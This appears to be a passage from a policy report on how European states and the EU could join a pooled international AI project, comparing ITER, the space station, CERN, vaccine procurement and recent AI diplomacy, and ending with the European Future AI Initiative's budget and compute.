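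None of these budgets comes close to the roughly €16 billion that an average founder other than the United States would owe under Forethought's plan. Germany's entire €5 billion programme would cover less than a third. €16 billion is under 0.4% of Germany's annual economic output, just over 0.5% of France's and about 1.4% of the Netherlands'. All three could raise the additional money if their parliaments considered the project important enough.

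Germany has the most room to borrow, but its current plans are for industrial AI. In October it was preparing a partnership with the chip designer Nvidia that would put hundreds of millions of euros into AI for German factories, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Deal mit Nvidia*. France has less financial freedom, since the Council opened an excessive deficit procedure against it in 2024, but its armed forces ministry set up an AI agency that same year with an annual budget of about €300 million. The agency has a classified supercomputer near Paris that no other country has a share in.

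Germany's half of JUPITER is the largest block of public computing time that any of the three could offer today. At the rate assumed earlier, it would need more than six and a half years to perform 10^27 operations. The newest chips in Jean Zay, a French national machine, would need about 54 years. France will get a share of Alice Recoque in 2027, but the Union is paying for about half of that computer, and the Netherlands and Greece are partners in it.

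Smaller countries usually have to share an AI factory. Finland proposed its factory with Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission receives seven proposals for AI Factories*. The Finnish government can offer its own share of the computing time to a pooled project, but not Poland's, and it would need Norway's agreement even though Norway isn't in the Union.

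Much of the compute in France is private. Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU at its Paris campus, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, Associated Press, 2026). The French government could ask or pay Mistral for time on it, but would need the company's agreement, as it would for the model weights. The government can at least bring industry leaders together. A photograph published by Hürriyet Daily News shows Mensch at the Élysée on 2 December with the chief executives of ASML and Siemens.

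Germany would find it easier to commit a public laboratory. The federal government owns 90% of the Jülich research centre and North Rhine-Westphalia owns the rest, so together they could make a pooled project part of its work. Jülich's staff know how to run very large computers, which the project would need, but they haven't built a model that competes with Mistral's.

The Netherlands has influence through export licences. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and it needs Dutch licences to export its most advanced equipment outside the Union. The government doesn't own ASML and can't direct the company's stake in Mistral, but it could promise to coordinate export licences with the other members of a project, within the EU's rules on dual-use goods. That would cost far less than €16 billion and might be worth more to Washington than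 anything in the table.

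## How was Europe represented in ITER, the space station, CERN and vaccine buying?

European governments have pooled expensive projects before, under very different arrangements. A single European body signed for all of them in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Several governments act as one partner in the International Space Station, while at CERN each state is a member in its own right. In 2020, four governments began buying COVID-19 vaccines as a group before the European Commission took over for all 27 member states.

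### ITER: one signature for Europe

Seven parties signed the ITER agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is legally separate from the Union but has the same member states and works through the same institutions. France hosts the reactor, but neither France nor any other member state is itself a party.

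Under Euratom's treaty, the Commission concludes an agreement once the Council has approved it by qualified majority. The Parliament has no veto, and national parliaments don't have to ratify the agreement if Euratom signs alone. The ITER agreement took effect in October 2007, eleven months after it was signed. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) let the new organisation hire staff and sign contracts in Europe before then. A pooled AI project couldn't use this procedure, because Euratom's powers cover only nuclear energy.

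The ITER agreement calls Euratom the "Host Party" and France the "Host State". Euratom must ensure that the project has a site with the necessary support, even if someone else provides it. French law governs safety, licensing and protection against sabotage. If the Union hosted part of an AI project in Germany on these terms, it would be responsible to the other partners for a site that German authorities license.

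Each party can send up to four representatives to the ITER Council. The parties must agree unanimously on the total budget, how costs are divided, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. On most other matters they try to reach consensus, and if that fails they vote, with weights that reflect their contributions. Europe contributes the most and therefore has the most votes on routine business, but any party, such as India, can block a budget increase.

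Euratom pays five elevenths of ITER's construction cost, or about 45%, and each of the other parties pays one eleventh. Euratom's share falls to 34% once the reactor is running. The parties contribute mostly by delivering components. They agreed on a value for each component in advance, and a party gets credit for that value regardless of the final cost. If Europe promised an AI project a data centre valued at €10 billion and it cost €15 billion to build, under ITER's method Europe would get credit for €10 billion and bear the extra €5 billion itself.

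Euratom delivers its parts for ITER through Fusion for Energy, an agency in Barcelona. The agency had 442 staff at the end of 2024, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025). About 80% of the agency's money comes from Euratom and about 20% from France. The member states have no seats of their own at ITER, but they sit on the agency's governing board.

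Europe made large concessions to get the reactor, which Japan also wanted. In a 2006 paper, the European Commission said that Euratom had promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. Euratom also let Japanese suppliers provide part of Europe's own contribution. That part was worth about 10% of the total construction cost, or more than a fifth of what Europe had promised to deliver.

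Europeans first had to settle a dispute among themselves over the site. Spain had offered one near Vandellòs, in Catalonia, but in 2003 the member states chose France's. Spain got the headquarters of the agency instead.

### Who pays when ITER costs more

In 2001, planners expected ITER's construction to cost €5.9 billion, including €2.7 billion from Europe, according to Research Professional News' *Iter to cost Europe €10bn* (2017). By May 2010, Europe needed another €4.5 billion, and the Commission asked the member states for help, as EUbusiness' *Commission puts ITER funding in spotlight* (2010) reported. The Union then capped its spending on construction at €6.6 billion up to 2020.

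Even under this cap, the Union had to find €1.3 billion in its 2012 and 2013 budgets to cover the overrun. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, which opposes the project, complained in its press release *ITER nuclear fusion* that negotiators had postponed deciding where €360 million of this would come from. The group feared that governments would take it from other research.

Since 2014, the law setting the Union's long-term budget has reserved a separate amount for ITER, according to the European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025). This makes it harder to take money from other programmes halfway through a budget period, but it hasn't kept costs down. In 2017 the Commission estimated that Europe would spend €18.2 billion on ITER and related work by 2035. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) gives the auditors' latest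 figure as €25.8 billion, including an increase of €4.2 billion. These estimates use different price years and cover different phases of the project, so they aren't directly comparable, but planners repeatedly underestimated the cost by a wide margin.

The most recent increase comes from a schedule that ITER's managers presented in 2024, which moves the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) attributes the delays to the pandemic, faulty components and a construction pause that the French nuclear regulator demanded. A host country's regulator can therefore delay a project even when that country isn't a party to the agreement.

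The auditors now doubt that Euratom can sustain the higher payments, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical and financial risks*. ITER already takes most of the nuclear research budget. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to increase EU support for civil nuclear research* (2025) reported that the Commission had proposed almost €6.7 billion for civil nuclear research up to 2032, with €5.8 billion going to ITER. That would leave less than €1 billion for everything else, including nuclear safety and medical uses of radiation.

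As the host party, Europe has no right to withdraw from the ITER agreement. The other parties may withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, though they still owe their share of the construction cost. Europe also can't change how the parties divide the costs without their unanimous agreement.

### Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Russia

Switzerland isn't a party to ITER, but the agreement covered it in 2006 because it was fully associated with Euratom's fusion programme. In 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a general treaty with the Union. Although that dispute had nothing to do with fusion, the Commission then declined to associate Switzerland with the new research programmes. Swiss participation in ITER lapsed, and the country's scientists and companies lost their place. The two sides signed an agreement in November 2025 that provides for Switzerland to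 return from 2026.

The United Kingdom also took part in ITER through Euratom, so it left the project with Brexit. It negotiated terms for returning, but in 2023 the government decided to spend the money on its own fusion programme instead. The European Court of Auditors notes that the country remains outside Euratom's fusion programme. The UK would need the consent of all seven existing parties, including Russia, to join ITER as a separate party.

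Russia has kept its place despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a party. Omitting such a procedure from an AI agreement would be more dangerous, especially if each founder held part of the key to an encrypted model, as Forethought proposes.

### The space station: several governments, one partner

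Fifteen governments signed the current space station agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. Eleven of them were European, including Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the Union. The *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (1998), published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, lists them as member states of the European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental organisation that isn't part of the Union. Together they form one "European Partner", alongside the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada.

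The space station's legal arrangements have three levels. Governments settled the main principles in the 1998 agreement, NASA, the American space agency, has a memorandum with each of the other agencies, and more detailed arrangements cover day-to-day work. The *ESA/NASA ISS Memorandum of Understanding* covers matters such as finance, the station's later development and disputes. Because of this structure, engineers can change technical details without asking parliaments to ratify a new treaty. In *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)*, Ferrazzani and Farand (2014) consider the structure the right choice and find the agreement still suitable more than 25 years after the partners concluded its first version.

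Europe could join the agreement once at least four of the eleven European states had ratified it and the chair of ESA's council had given formal notification. Spain ratified in 1999, Switzerland in 2000 and Sweden in January 2002, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. But the agreement took effect for these countries only on 28 June 2005, more than four years after it did for the United States. The United Kingdom signed, but the database lists no British ratification.

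The threshold therefore prevented one reluctant parliament from keeping Europe out, but Europe was still slow to join. Governments avoided a long pause in the work by signing an interim arrangement in 1998. They promised that, until the agreement took effect, they would follow it as far as their existing laws allowed.

ESA runs its space station work as an optional programme, so its member states choose whether to take part and how much to pay. Germany, France and Italy covered nearly 90% of the development costs. In return, ESA tries to give each country's industry contracts roughly in proportion to what that country pays. This rule helps finance ministers defend the spending at home, although it can stop ESA from choosing the cheapest supplier.

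ESA's access to national budgets remained limited after states joined the European Partner. France declared on signing that its share of the space station's common operating costs could not exceed the amount set by its own budget procedure, according to Verdragenbank. An AI project could face the same problem if it relied on yearly payments approved by several European parliaments.

ESA owns Europe's laboratory module, Columbus, on behalf of the European Partner. It keeps 51% of the module's space for experiments and gives most of the rest to NASA in return for services such as power and transport. ESA also receives 8.3% of the crew time and other shared resources for research outside the Russian part of the station. It owes the same percentage of the common operating costs, which it has paid mainly by barter. It sent five cargo ships to the station between 2008 and 2014 and later supplied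 service modules for NASA's Orion spacecraft.

The European Partner chooses who uses its share and can trade or sell part of it, but it needs the agreement of all the partners to let a country outside the partnership use Columbus. If a pooled AI project with a million chips gave Europe the same 8.3%, a European agency could allocate time equivalent to 83,000 chips, more than three times JUPITER's capacity. It would need the other partners' consent to give any of that time to an outsider.

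The space station partners try to decide by consensus. NASA leads the station's management, and its representatives can settle many questions when the partners disagree. ESA speaks for Europe, so Germany and France have to resolve their differences beforehand. If one European state withdraws from the agreement, the European Partner keeps all its rights and obligations, so the remaining states have to take on the departing state's share.

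Europe's biggest practical problem was getting to the space station. ESA had planned to launch its Columbus laboratory on an American space shuttle in 2004, but NASA grounded the shuttles after the loss of Columbia in 2003. The laboratory flew in February 2008. ESA had paid for and built its contribution to the station but couldn't use it until NASA was ready to launch it.

### CERN: each state for itself

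CERN, which the "CERN for AI" proposals are named after, has only states as members. Twelve European countries signed its convention in 1953, and Slovenia became the 25th member in 2025. Existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one.

The Union is an observer at CERN, so its representative can attend open sessions of the council but can't vote. The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Serbia and Israel can vote, though none is in the Union. Luxembourg and Malta are in the Union but have never been full members of CERN. No European institution could claim to represent CERN's members without leaving out some countries and adding others.

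CERN's members contribute according to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the total but has one vote, like Estonia. CERN uses the money to employ its own staff and build its own accelerators, while universities and national institutes provide much of the equipment for the detectors. A member state meets most of its obligations by paying on time. A government without a leading AI company might like a pooled project on these terms, because it wouldn't have to persuade anyone to hand over model weights or engineers.

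The Union supports CERN without being a member. It funds research there through grants, and in 2002 the European Investment Bank, the Union's lending arm, approved a €300 million loan to help build the Large Hadron Collider. The Commission has also named CERN's proposed next collider as one of the projects the Union's next research programme could support. The United States isn't a member either, but it contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors. Outsiders can therefore pay for particular equipment without getting a vote on how CERN runs.

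In 2001 CERN's managers disclosed that the collider would cost much more than planned. Its members wouldn't pay more, so CERN cut other work, borrowed and spread the payments over more years. An AI laboratory that did the same could fall behind before its machines were ready.

States can also leave CERN. Spain withdrew in 1969, mainly because of the cost, and returned in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to free money for other research, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks. CERN continued without much difficulty after Spain left. Leaving a pooled AI project could do more damage if the departing state hosted a data centre, or if its engineers had already copied the model weights.

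### Vaccines: four governments, then the Commission

In June 2020 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands formed the Inclusive Vaccines Alliance. On 13 June they announced a deal with the drug company AstraZeneca for up to 400 million doses and offered to include other EU countries. Smaller states feared having to wait while the large ones bought first. Within days the Commission and all 27 governments agreed that the Commission would buy for everyone, and it signed the final contract with AstraZeneca in August.

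The Union had weak powers to buy vaccines because the EU treaties leave most health policy to the member states and give the Union a supporting role. The German MEP Monika Hohlmeier said that the Commission had to act at the start of the pandemic without formally having competence (Agence Europe, *European Court of Auditors report on vaccine procurement discussed in European Parliament*). The Commission relied on an emergency aid regulation and on an agreement in which the member states authorised it to sign contracts on their behalf (Council of the EU, 2022). Governments gave it a temporary mandate without changing the treaties.

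The member states also kept control of how the Commission used this mandate. A steering board with representatives of all the member states oversaw the talks and approved contracts before they were signed. The Commission negotiated alongside officials from seven countries, including all four members of the original alliance. A government could opt out of a proposed contract within five working days.

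The EU budget provided more than €2 billion in advance payments, which helped companies expand production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Governments then paid for the doses, which the Commission divided among them by population unless they agreed otherwise.

The agreement barred member states from starting their own purchases from the same manufacturers. But in September 2020, Germany signed a memorandum with BioNTech for 30 million extra doses while the Commission was negotiating with the company. Commission President von der Leyen insisted in January 2021 that the ban was legally binding, but the Commission never took Germany to court. The German government maintained that its extra doses would not delay deliveries to other countries.

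Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines, and Slovakia bought the Russian one. Slovakia's purchase caused a government crisis, and the prime minister stepped down. The ban didn't cover either country's purchases because the Commission had no contracts with the manufacturers. An AI agreement that copied the ban would likewise leave France free to make its own deal with any laboratory that the joint negotiators had not approached.

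Joint buying eventually secured plenty of vaccine. By the end of 2021 the Union had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). About 80% of adults in the Union were fully vaccinated by then.

The first months went much worse. The European Court of Auditors found that the Union had started buying later than the United Kingdom and the United States. Those two countries had negotiated priority access to vaccines, but none of the Union's eight advance contracts gave it any, according to a summary by the court. The Commission didn't fully analyse the problems of producing and supplying vaccines until it had signed most of the contracts, and the steering board had no expert in logistics and supply chains.

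In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million of the 120 million doses the Union had expected. The Commission sued, and in June a Brussels court ordered the company to deliver 50 million more by late September, far fewer than the Commission had demanded. Later contracts included penalties and stronger delivery terms.

The Union had more power over exports, because trade policy is its exclusive competence. From the end of January 2021, companies needed authorisation to send vaccines to many countries outside the Union. In March, Italy used the new rules, with the Commission's approval, to stop a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. The export controls kept some doses in Europe but couldn't increase production.

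The largest vaccine contract, for up to 1.8 billion doses, was with Pfizer and BioNTech. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive before the deal, and the Commission gave the European Court of Auditors no records of the preliminary talks. In 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not plausibly explained why it couldn't produce the messages.

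Many governments ended up with more vaccine than they could use. Poland refused further deliveries, and in 2023 Pfizer sued it in Brussels to make it pay for 60 million doses under a contract the Commission had signed. Anyone negotiating AI contracts for 27 countries would have the same difficulty if prices fell or a government changed its mind.

### How the four cases compare with AI

| | ITER | Space station | CERN | Vaccines |
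|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed for Europe? | Euratom | Eleven governments, as one partner | Each member state | The Commission, for 27 governments |
| Who paid? | The EU budget and France | States in ESA's programme | Each member state, by national income | The EU budget for advances, governments for doses |
| Who delivered? | Fusion for Energy | ESA and its contractors | CERN, with universities and institutes | Drug companies |
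| Who voted? | Euratom, with weight based on contributions | ESA, usually by consensus with the other partners | Each member state, with one vote | Governments on the steering board, each with an opt-out |
| What went wrong? | Large overruns and long delays | Late ratification and a delayed launch | Withdrawals and a funding gap | A late start and weak delivery terms |

In ITER, the space station and CERN, public bodies own most of the important equipment. Governments paid for it, so they could decide to share it. Vaccines are closer to AI because private companies owned the technology. But the Commission bought only doses, and the companies kept their patents and manufacturing know-how. Buying doses is similar to buying online access to Mistral's models. Pooling would mean asking for the weights and training methods, which is more like asking BioNTech to share its recipe with a group that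 includes its competitors.

A pooled AI project would also need faster decisions than most of these arrangements provide. AI companies release new leading models several times a year, while ITER's council normally meets twice a year and the Europeans took more than seven years to bring the space station agreement into force. But the station offers a useful precedent for emergencies. If a fire breaks out or the air starts to leak, the crew and flight controllers follow procedures that the partners have already agreed on, without waiting for ESA to consult its member states. The partners in an AI project could similarly authorise technical staff to stop a dangerous training run and explain the decision to governments afterwards.

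CERN differs most from frontier AI in its lack of secrecy. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish or otherwise share its results. ITER's members have also promised to share what they learn as widely as is appropriate. The space station partners can mark and restrict the use of some sensitive technical data they exchange. The vaccine contracts and production methods were confidential, but a leaked contract could embarrass the Commission without letting anyone make the vaccine, whereas an AI model's leaked weights would let the recipient run it.

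The ITER agreement doesn't require any party to transfer equipment or technology in breach of its own export control laws, an exception that AI negotiators would probably want to copy. With a similar exception, the United States could join a pooled project and still refuse to send the weights of its best models to Europe. France could also withhold the weights of Mistral's models if it put them under national export control.

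## Who has spoken for Europe in AI diplomacy so far?

Europe has already had to decide who represents it in several AI negotiations, none of which concerned pooling models or computers. The Union joined the first binding international treaty on AI, and its member states did not join separately. In the G7, at the AI summits and in the network of AI safety institutes, the Union takes part alongside some of its member states, and their number depends largely on who sends the invitations.

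### A treaty that only the Union joined

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU, but its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries. In 2022 it began drafting a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which obliges its parties to make sure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That November, the EU's own Council authorised the Commission to negotiate for the Union. The United States, Canada and Japan also took part in the talks, and the Council of Europe adopted the text in May 2024.

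Two weeks after the Union adopted the AI Act, the European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) that the Union should sign alone. It relied on the ERTA rule, which gives the Union the sole right to make an agreement that may affect common EU rules.

To apply the rule, the Commission compared what the convention and the AI Act cover. Both apply to public authorities and private companies, and both leave out national security, defence and research. They also take their definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The convention's principles on matters such as transparency and risk assessment correspond to more detailed duties in the Act. Since EU law already covered most of what the convention would regulate, the Commission concluded that the EU had exclusive competence.

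The exception for minimum standards wouldn't have helped a government that wanted to sign the convention itself. The convention sets only a minimum standard and lets its parties protect people more strictly, but most of the AI Act's rules are uniform.

The Council approved the Union's signature on 28 August 2024 but left for later the decision on whether the Union would be bound. The Union signed in Vilnius on 5 September. Nine countries signed the same day, including the United Kingdom, Norway and the United States, but no EU member state did.

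The remaining steps took 20 months. The Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of the European Union concluded the agreement on 21 April, and the Union ratified it on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). No national parliament had to approve it, so even when the Union acts alone, a fairly uncontroversial treaty takes roughly this long.

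The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so the Union's ratification isn't enough by itself. The Union isn't a member of the Council of Europe, and its 27 countries are staying out of the treaty, so those three have to come from the other 19 members, such as Norway or Ukraine.

### What the governments asked for in return

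In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, the member states' governments accepted that only the Union should become a party, but they attached conditions that limit how freely the Commission can speak for them.

One condition of the decision is that the Commission must not discuss or take a position on activities that protect national security interests when the parties meet. This causes little trouble under the convention, which doesn't apply to those activities. In a pooled project, however, the parties would have to discuss attempts to steal model weights, and if Europe's only representative had the same instructions, it would have to stay silent on them.

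The governments also want the Union to have 27 votes at these meetings, one for each member state. If the other 19 Council of Europe countries all joined, the Union would have 59% of the votes, compared with 5% if it had one vote. Countries outside Europe can also join, which would lower both figures. The parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any party could block rules that gave the Union a majority.

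Under the decision, if the Union can't get 27 votes, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the convention alongside the Union. The EU treaties allow this because the Union can empower its members to act even where its competence is exclusive. So even when the Union has the sole right to sign, the member states could regain national seats for the sake of voting strength, with the Union's permission.

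In the meantime, each government may send one representative to accompany the Commission's delegation. The Commission must involve the Council in preparing every position it takes, including those without legal effects. The governments also insisted on assessing each future AI agreement separately, so the Commission can't cite the convention as proof that every AI treaty is for the Union to conclude.

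The convention is a good precedent for the Union accepting a pooled project's rules. The Union promised to apply the convention's principles to private companies in all 27 countries, which it could do because the AI Act already binds them. A French or Dutch signature would have covered only one country and might have conflicted with the Act.

The convention is a much weaker precedent for the other contributions. It requires no chips, weights or engineers, and the Union's only payment under it is a share of the cost of the parties' meetings. It also generally excludes research and development on AI systems that aren't yet available for use, which would take up most of a pooled project's time. The Commission won its argument by showing that a treaty and the AI Act covered nearly the same subjects, which it couldn't show for a treaty about training unreleased models together.

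### Seats at the summits

Most AI diplomacy produces non-binding declarations. Member states can therefore sign them with less legal risk than they would face with a treaty, and the Union usually signs too. But the Commission can't sign for the Union entirely on its own authority. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding agreement with Switzerland because the Council hadn't approved it.

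European representation varies across the official lists of participants and signatories. The table counts the Union and its member states, but not European countries outside the Union, such as the United Kingdom and Norway.

| Setting | EU member states | Seats held by the Union and its members |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | France, Germany, Italy | 4 of 8 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | 7 of 29 |
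| Seoul Declaration by leaders, May 2024 | France, Germany, Italy | 4 of 11 |
| Seoul statement by ministers, May 2024 | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | 6 of 28 |
| Network of AI safety institutes at its launch, November 2024 | France | 2 of 10 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | All 27 | 28 of about 60 |

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies, and the Union takes part in its meetings through the presidents of the European Council and the Commission. In 2023, through the Hiroshima process, the G7 agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The Union helped negotiate them, but it never chairs the group. The chair rotates among the seven countries, and Italy held it in 2024 and France in 2026.

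The British government organised the first summit, at Bletchley, to discuss the risks of frontier AI, and included six of the Union's 27 countries. Poland and Sweden, among others, were represented only through the Union. In Seoul, the leaders' declaration included only the three EU countries that also belong to the G7. France took the opposite approach in Paris, where all 27 signed. The EU treaties hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so the number of EU countries taking part depended on what each host wanted from its summit.

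Every EU government signed the Paris statement, but that didn't give Europe more influence over the countries that mattered most. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign. The United States did join the declaration that followed the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations.

The safety-institute network's work is closer to that of a pooled project, because its members test models and compare their methods. The Commission's AI Office represents the Union, and France takes part separately. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent that led to the network, but neither was a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

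The two European members, the AI Office and France, contribute different things. The AI Office can require a developer to let it evaluate a model, which the British and American institutes can't do. France contributes researchers from its national laboratories, who can work with foreign colleagues without being part of a regulator. A company might speak more openly to them than to the office that could fine it.

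The Union and national governments signed together again in September 2026, when the Commission joined 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models.

### What the leaders agreed in Dublin

EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. European Council President António Costa chaired the meeting, and the 27 heads of state or government and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen attended. Costa wanted them to discuss the Union's competitiveness and sovereignty, and how it could contribute to international cooperation on AI governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

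*Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) describes the first part of the agenda as a debate on how Europe could become a leading and independent AI producer. The second part covered AI's risks and Europe's role in governing advanced AI. The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

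EU leaders announced no common position on international AI talks at the meeting. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, but he didn't name a negotiator or say what Europe would ask for. The leaders also made no new binding financial commitments, according to *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026). They will discuss AI again in February 2027.

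The Irish presidency of the Council of the EU's page *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* describes this kind of meeting as a place for open discussion and strategic reflection. Only the Council could give a negotiating mandate, so it would be unfair to expect much more from the meeting. Leaders could still have told their ministers what they wanted on pooled AI, but apparently they did not.

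The leaders discussed who should speak for Europe, but only in the peace talks over Ukraine. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) reported that morning that a dispute over this was expected to dominate the meeting. In the afternoon, Costa announced a team of the EU institutions and five countries: France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. He called for "one clear and united voice", yet the team has seven members, counting the European Council and the Commission separately. Zhao and colleagues cite EUobserver's view that this largely formalised an existing arrangement. The leaders didn't settle whether to appoint a single envoy.

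A similar team could negotiate Europe's place in a pooled AI project. It could include the United Kingdom, which has DeepMind and a well-regarded safety institute but no part in EU decisions. The Commission could deal with the AI Act while governments discussed security and their own money. But the 23 EU countries without a place on the team would have to rely on the two institutions. Choosing the team for its military and diplomatic weight would leave out the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines an AI project might want most.

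### When Washington and Beijing choose

The most important AI talks of the autumn took place when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and Europe was not included. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) argues that neither China nor the United States intends to slow down and that Europe isn't part of their conversation. Neither the EU nor any member state could have claimed to represent Europe at the talks, because nobody had asked for a European representative.

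The United States has approached individual European governments about chips. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. The Netherlands took part in the first meeting, while the Union was only a guest. Greece had signed the declaration by February 2026, but the Union hadn't. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump's plan to upgrade a US-led AI alliance, presumably this one, met resistance in Europe in November.

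China has made similar choices. During Xi's visit to Paris in May 2024, China and France issued a joint declaration on AI and its governance. Von der Leyen and French President Emmanuel Macron met Xi together in Paris the same day, but the EU was not a party to the declaration.

Governments with their own seats can reasonably argue that these seats give Europe more influence. France hosted an AI summit in Paris and set its agenda, which the Union has never done. It moved the discussion from safety towards investment, and von der Leyen used the occasion to announce a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. France and Italy also set the G7's agenda in the years they chaired it. If the Union had been Europe's only member in these groups, Europe would have had fewer diplomats at the meetings and would never have chaired them.

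Europe's extra seats are less of an advantage when decisions are made. The G7 and the summits work by consensus, so one European seat can block a text as well as four can. Extra seats help get a text adopted only if the Europeans agree, and they don't always. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the Union, then weeks later opposed the binding rules for foundation models that the European Parliament was demanding in the AI Act. An American or Japanese negotiator could have found European support for either position.

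Inviting only a few European countries does little harm when the result is a declaration. Sweden lost almost nothing by being absent from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and it signed the Paris statement in 2025. Being left out of a pooled project would matter more, because members would get votes, access to models and perhaps a data centre, and the founders might not offer the same terms to countries that joined later.

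Suppose the United States invited the Netherlands to join a pooled project and asked it to coordinate export licences for chip-making machines in return. The Dutch government could ask for time to consult the other 26 countries, but the United States could mention that Germany was also interested. EU law probably wouldn't make the Dutch wait unless the Union already had plans of its own. If they joined, the Union would be negotiating after its members had used some of their strongest leverage.

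## What does the seven-country European Future AI Initiative show?

The Netherlands did agree to pool AI resources, but only with other European countries. On 2 December 2026, it launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research lab, with Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland. President Macron chaired the Paris summit where they presented it, according to Paperjam's *IA*. The founders want to run the lab through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of legal entity that exists only in EU law and needs the Commission's approval.

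### What the lab is for

According to the Élysée, EFAI will take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than a university has. The founders hope it will keep top researchers in Europe and lead to new companies. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) presented EFAI to Polish readers as an attempt to stop relying on American and Chinese technology.

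It isn't clear how directly EFAI will compete with the leading American and Chinese labs. Telecompaper reports that it will work on frontier models, but the Élysée describes its research under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". Both descriptions could be accurate if the lab looks for new kinds of AI instead of building another chatbot. In that case, EFAI would have skilled researchers and promising methods to offer a pooled project, but perhaps no model that the other members wanted.

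The founders also want EFAI to practise open science. This would help the 20 EU countries outside the initiative, because they could use whatever it publishes. But it would weaken EFAI's bargaining position, since Japan or the United States could read the same papers without giving Europe anything. If EFAI joined a project that kept its model weights locked, as Forethought proposes, it would have to exempt that work from its own openness rules.

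### €160 million a year

The private partners, including AMD and Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of Lidl's German parent group), have pledged €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. With half of that annual sum, the lab could employ 400 people at a cost of €200,000 each. That would be a substantial research institute, but the whole pledge is only a twentieth of the €16 billion that the average non-US founder would owe under Forethought's plan.

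At least €200 million of the €1 billion the founders have announced must come from elsewhere, unless that total includes the value of some of the computing time.

AMD is an American company, which makes its role slightly awkward in a project about European independence. It probably has a commercial interest too, since researchers who write software for its chips help it compete with Nvidia. AMD's money is still useful, and a company can fund a lab without controlling it. But the governments will have to decide whether donors get early access to results or a say in the research.

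Mistral is instead one of the eight companies, along with Airbus and BMW, that made a separate pledge at the same summit. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reports that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year. That figure is a forecast and is not part of EFAI's budget.

### What 100 million GPU hours can do

The participating countries plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so this is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

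| | Chips running all year | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM's grant | about 1,100 | 10 million in total |
| EFAI's plan | about 11,400 | 100 million a year |
| One of the largest AI factories | 25,000 | 219 million a year |
| A 100,000-chip site | 100,000 | 876 million a year |

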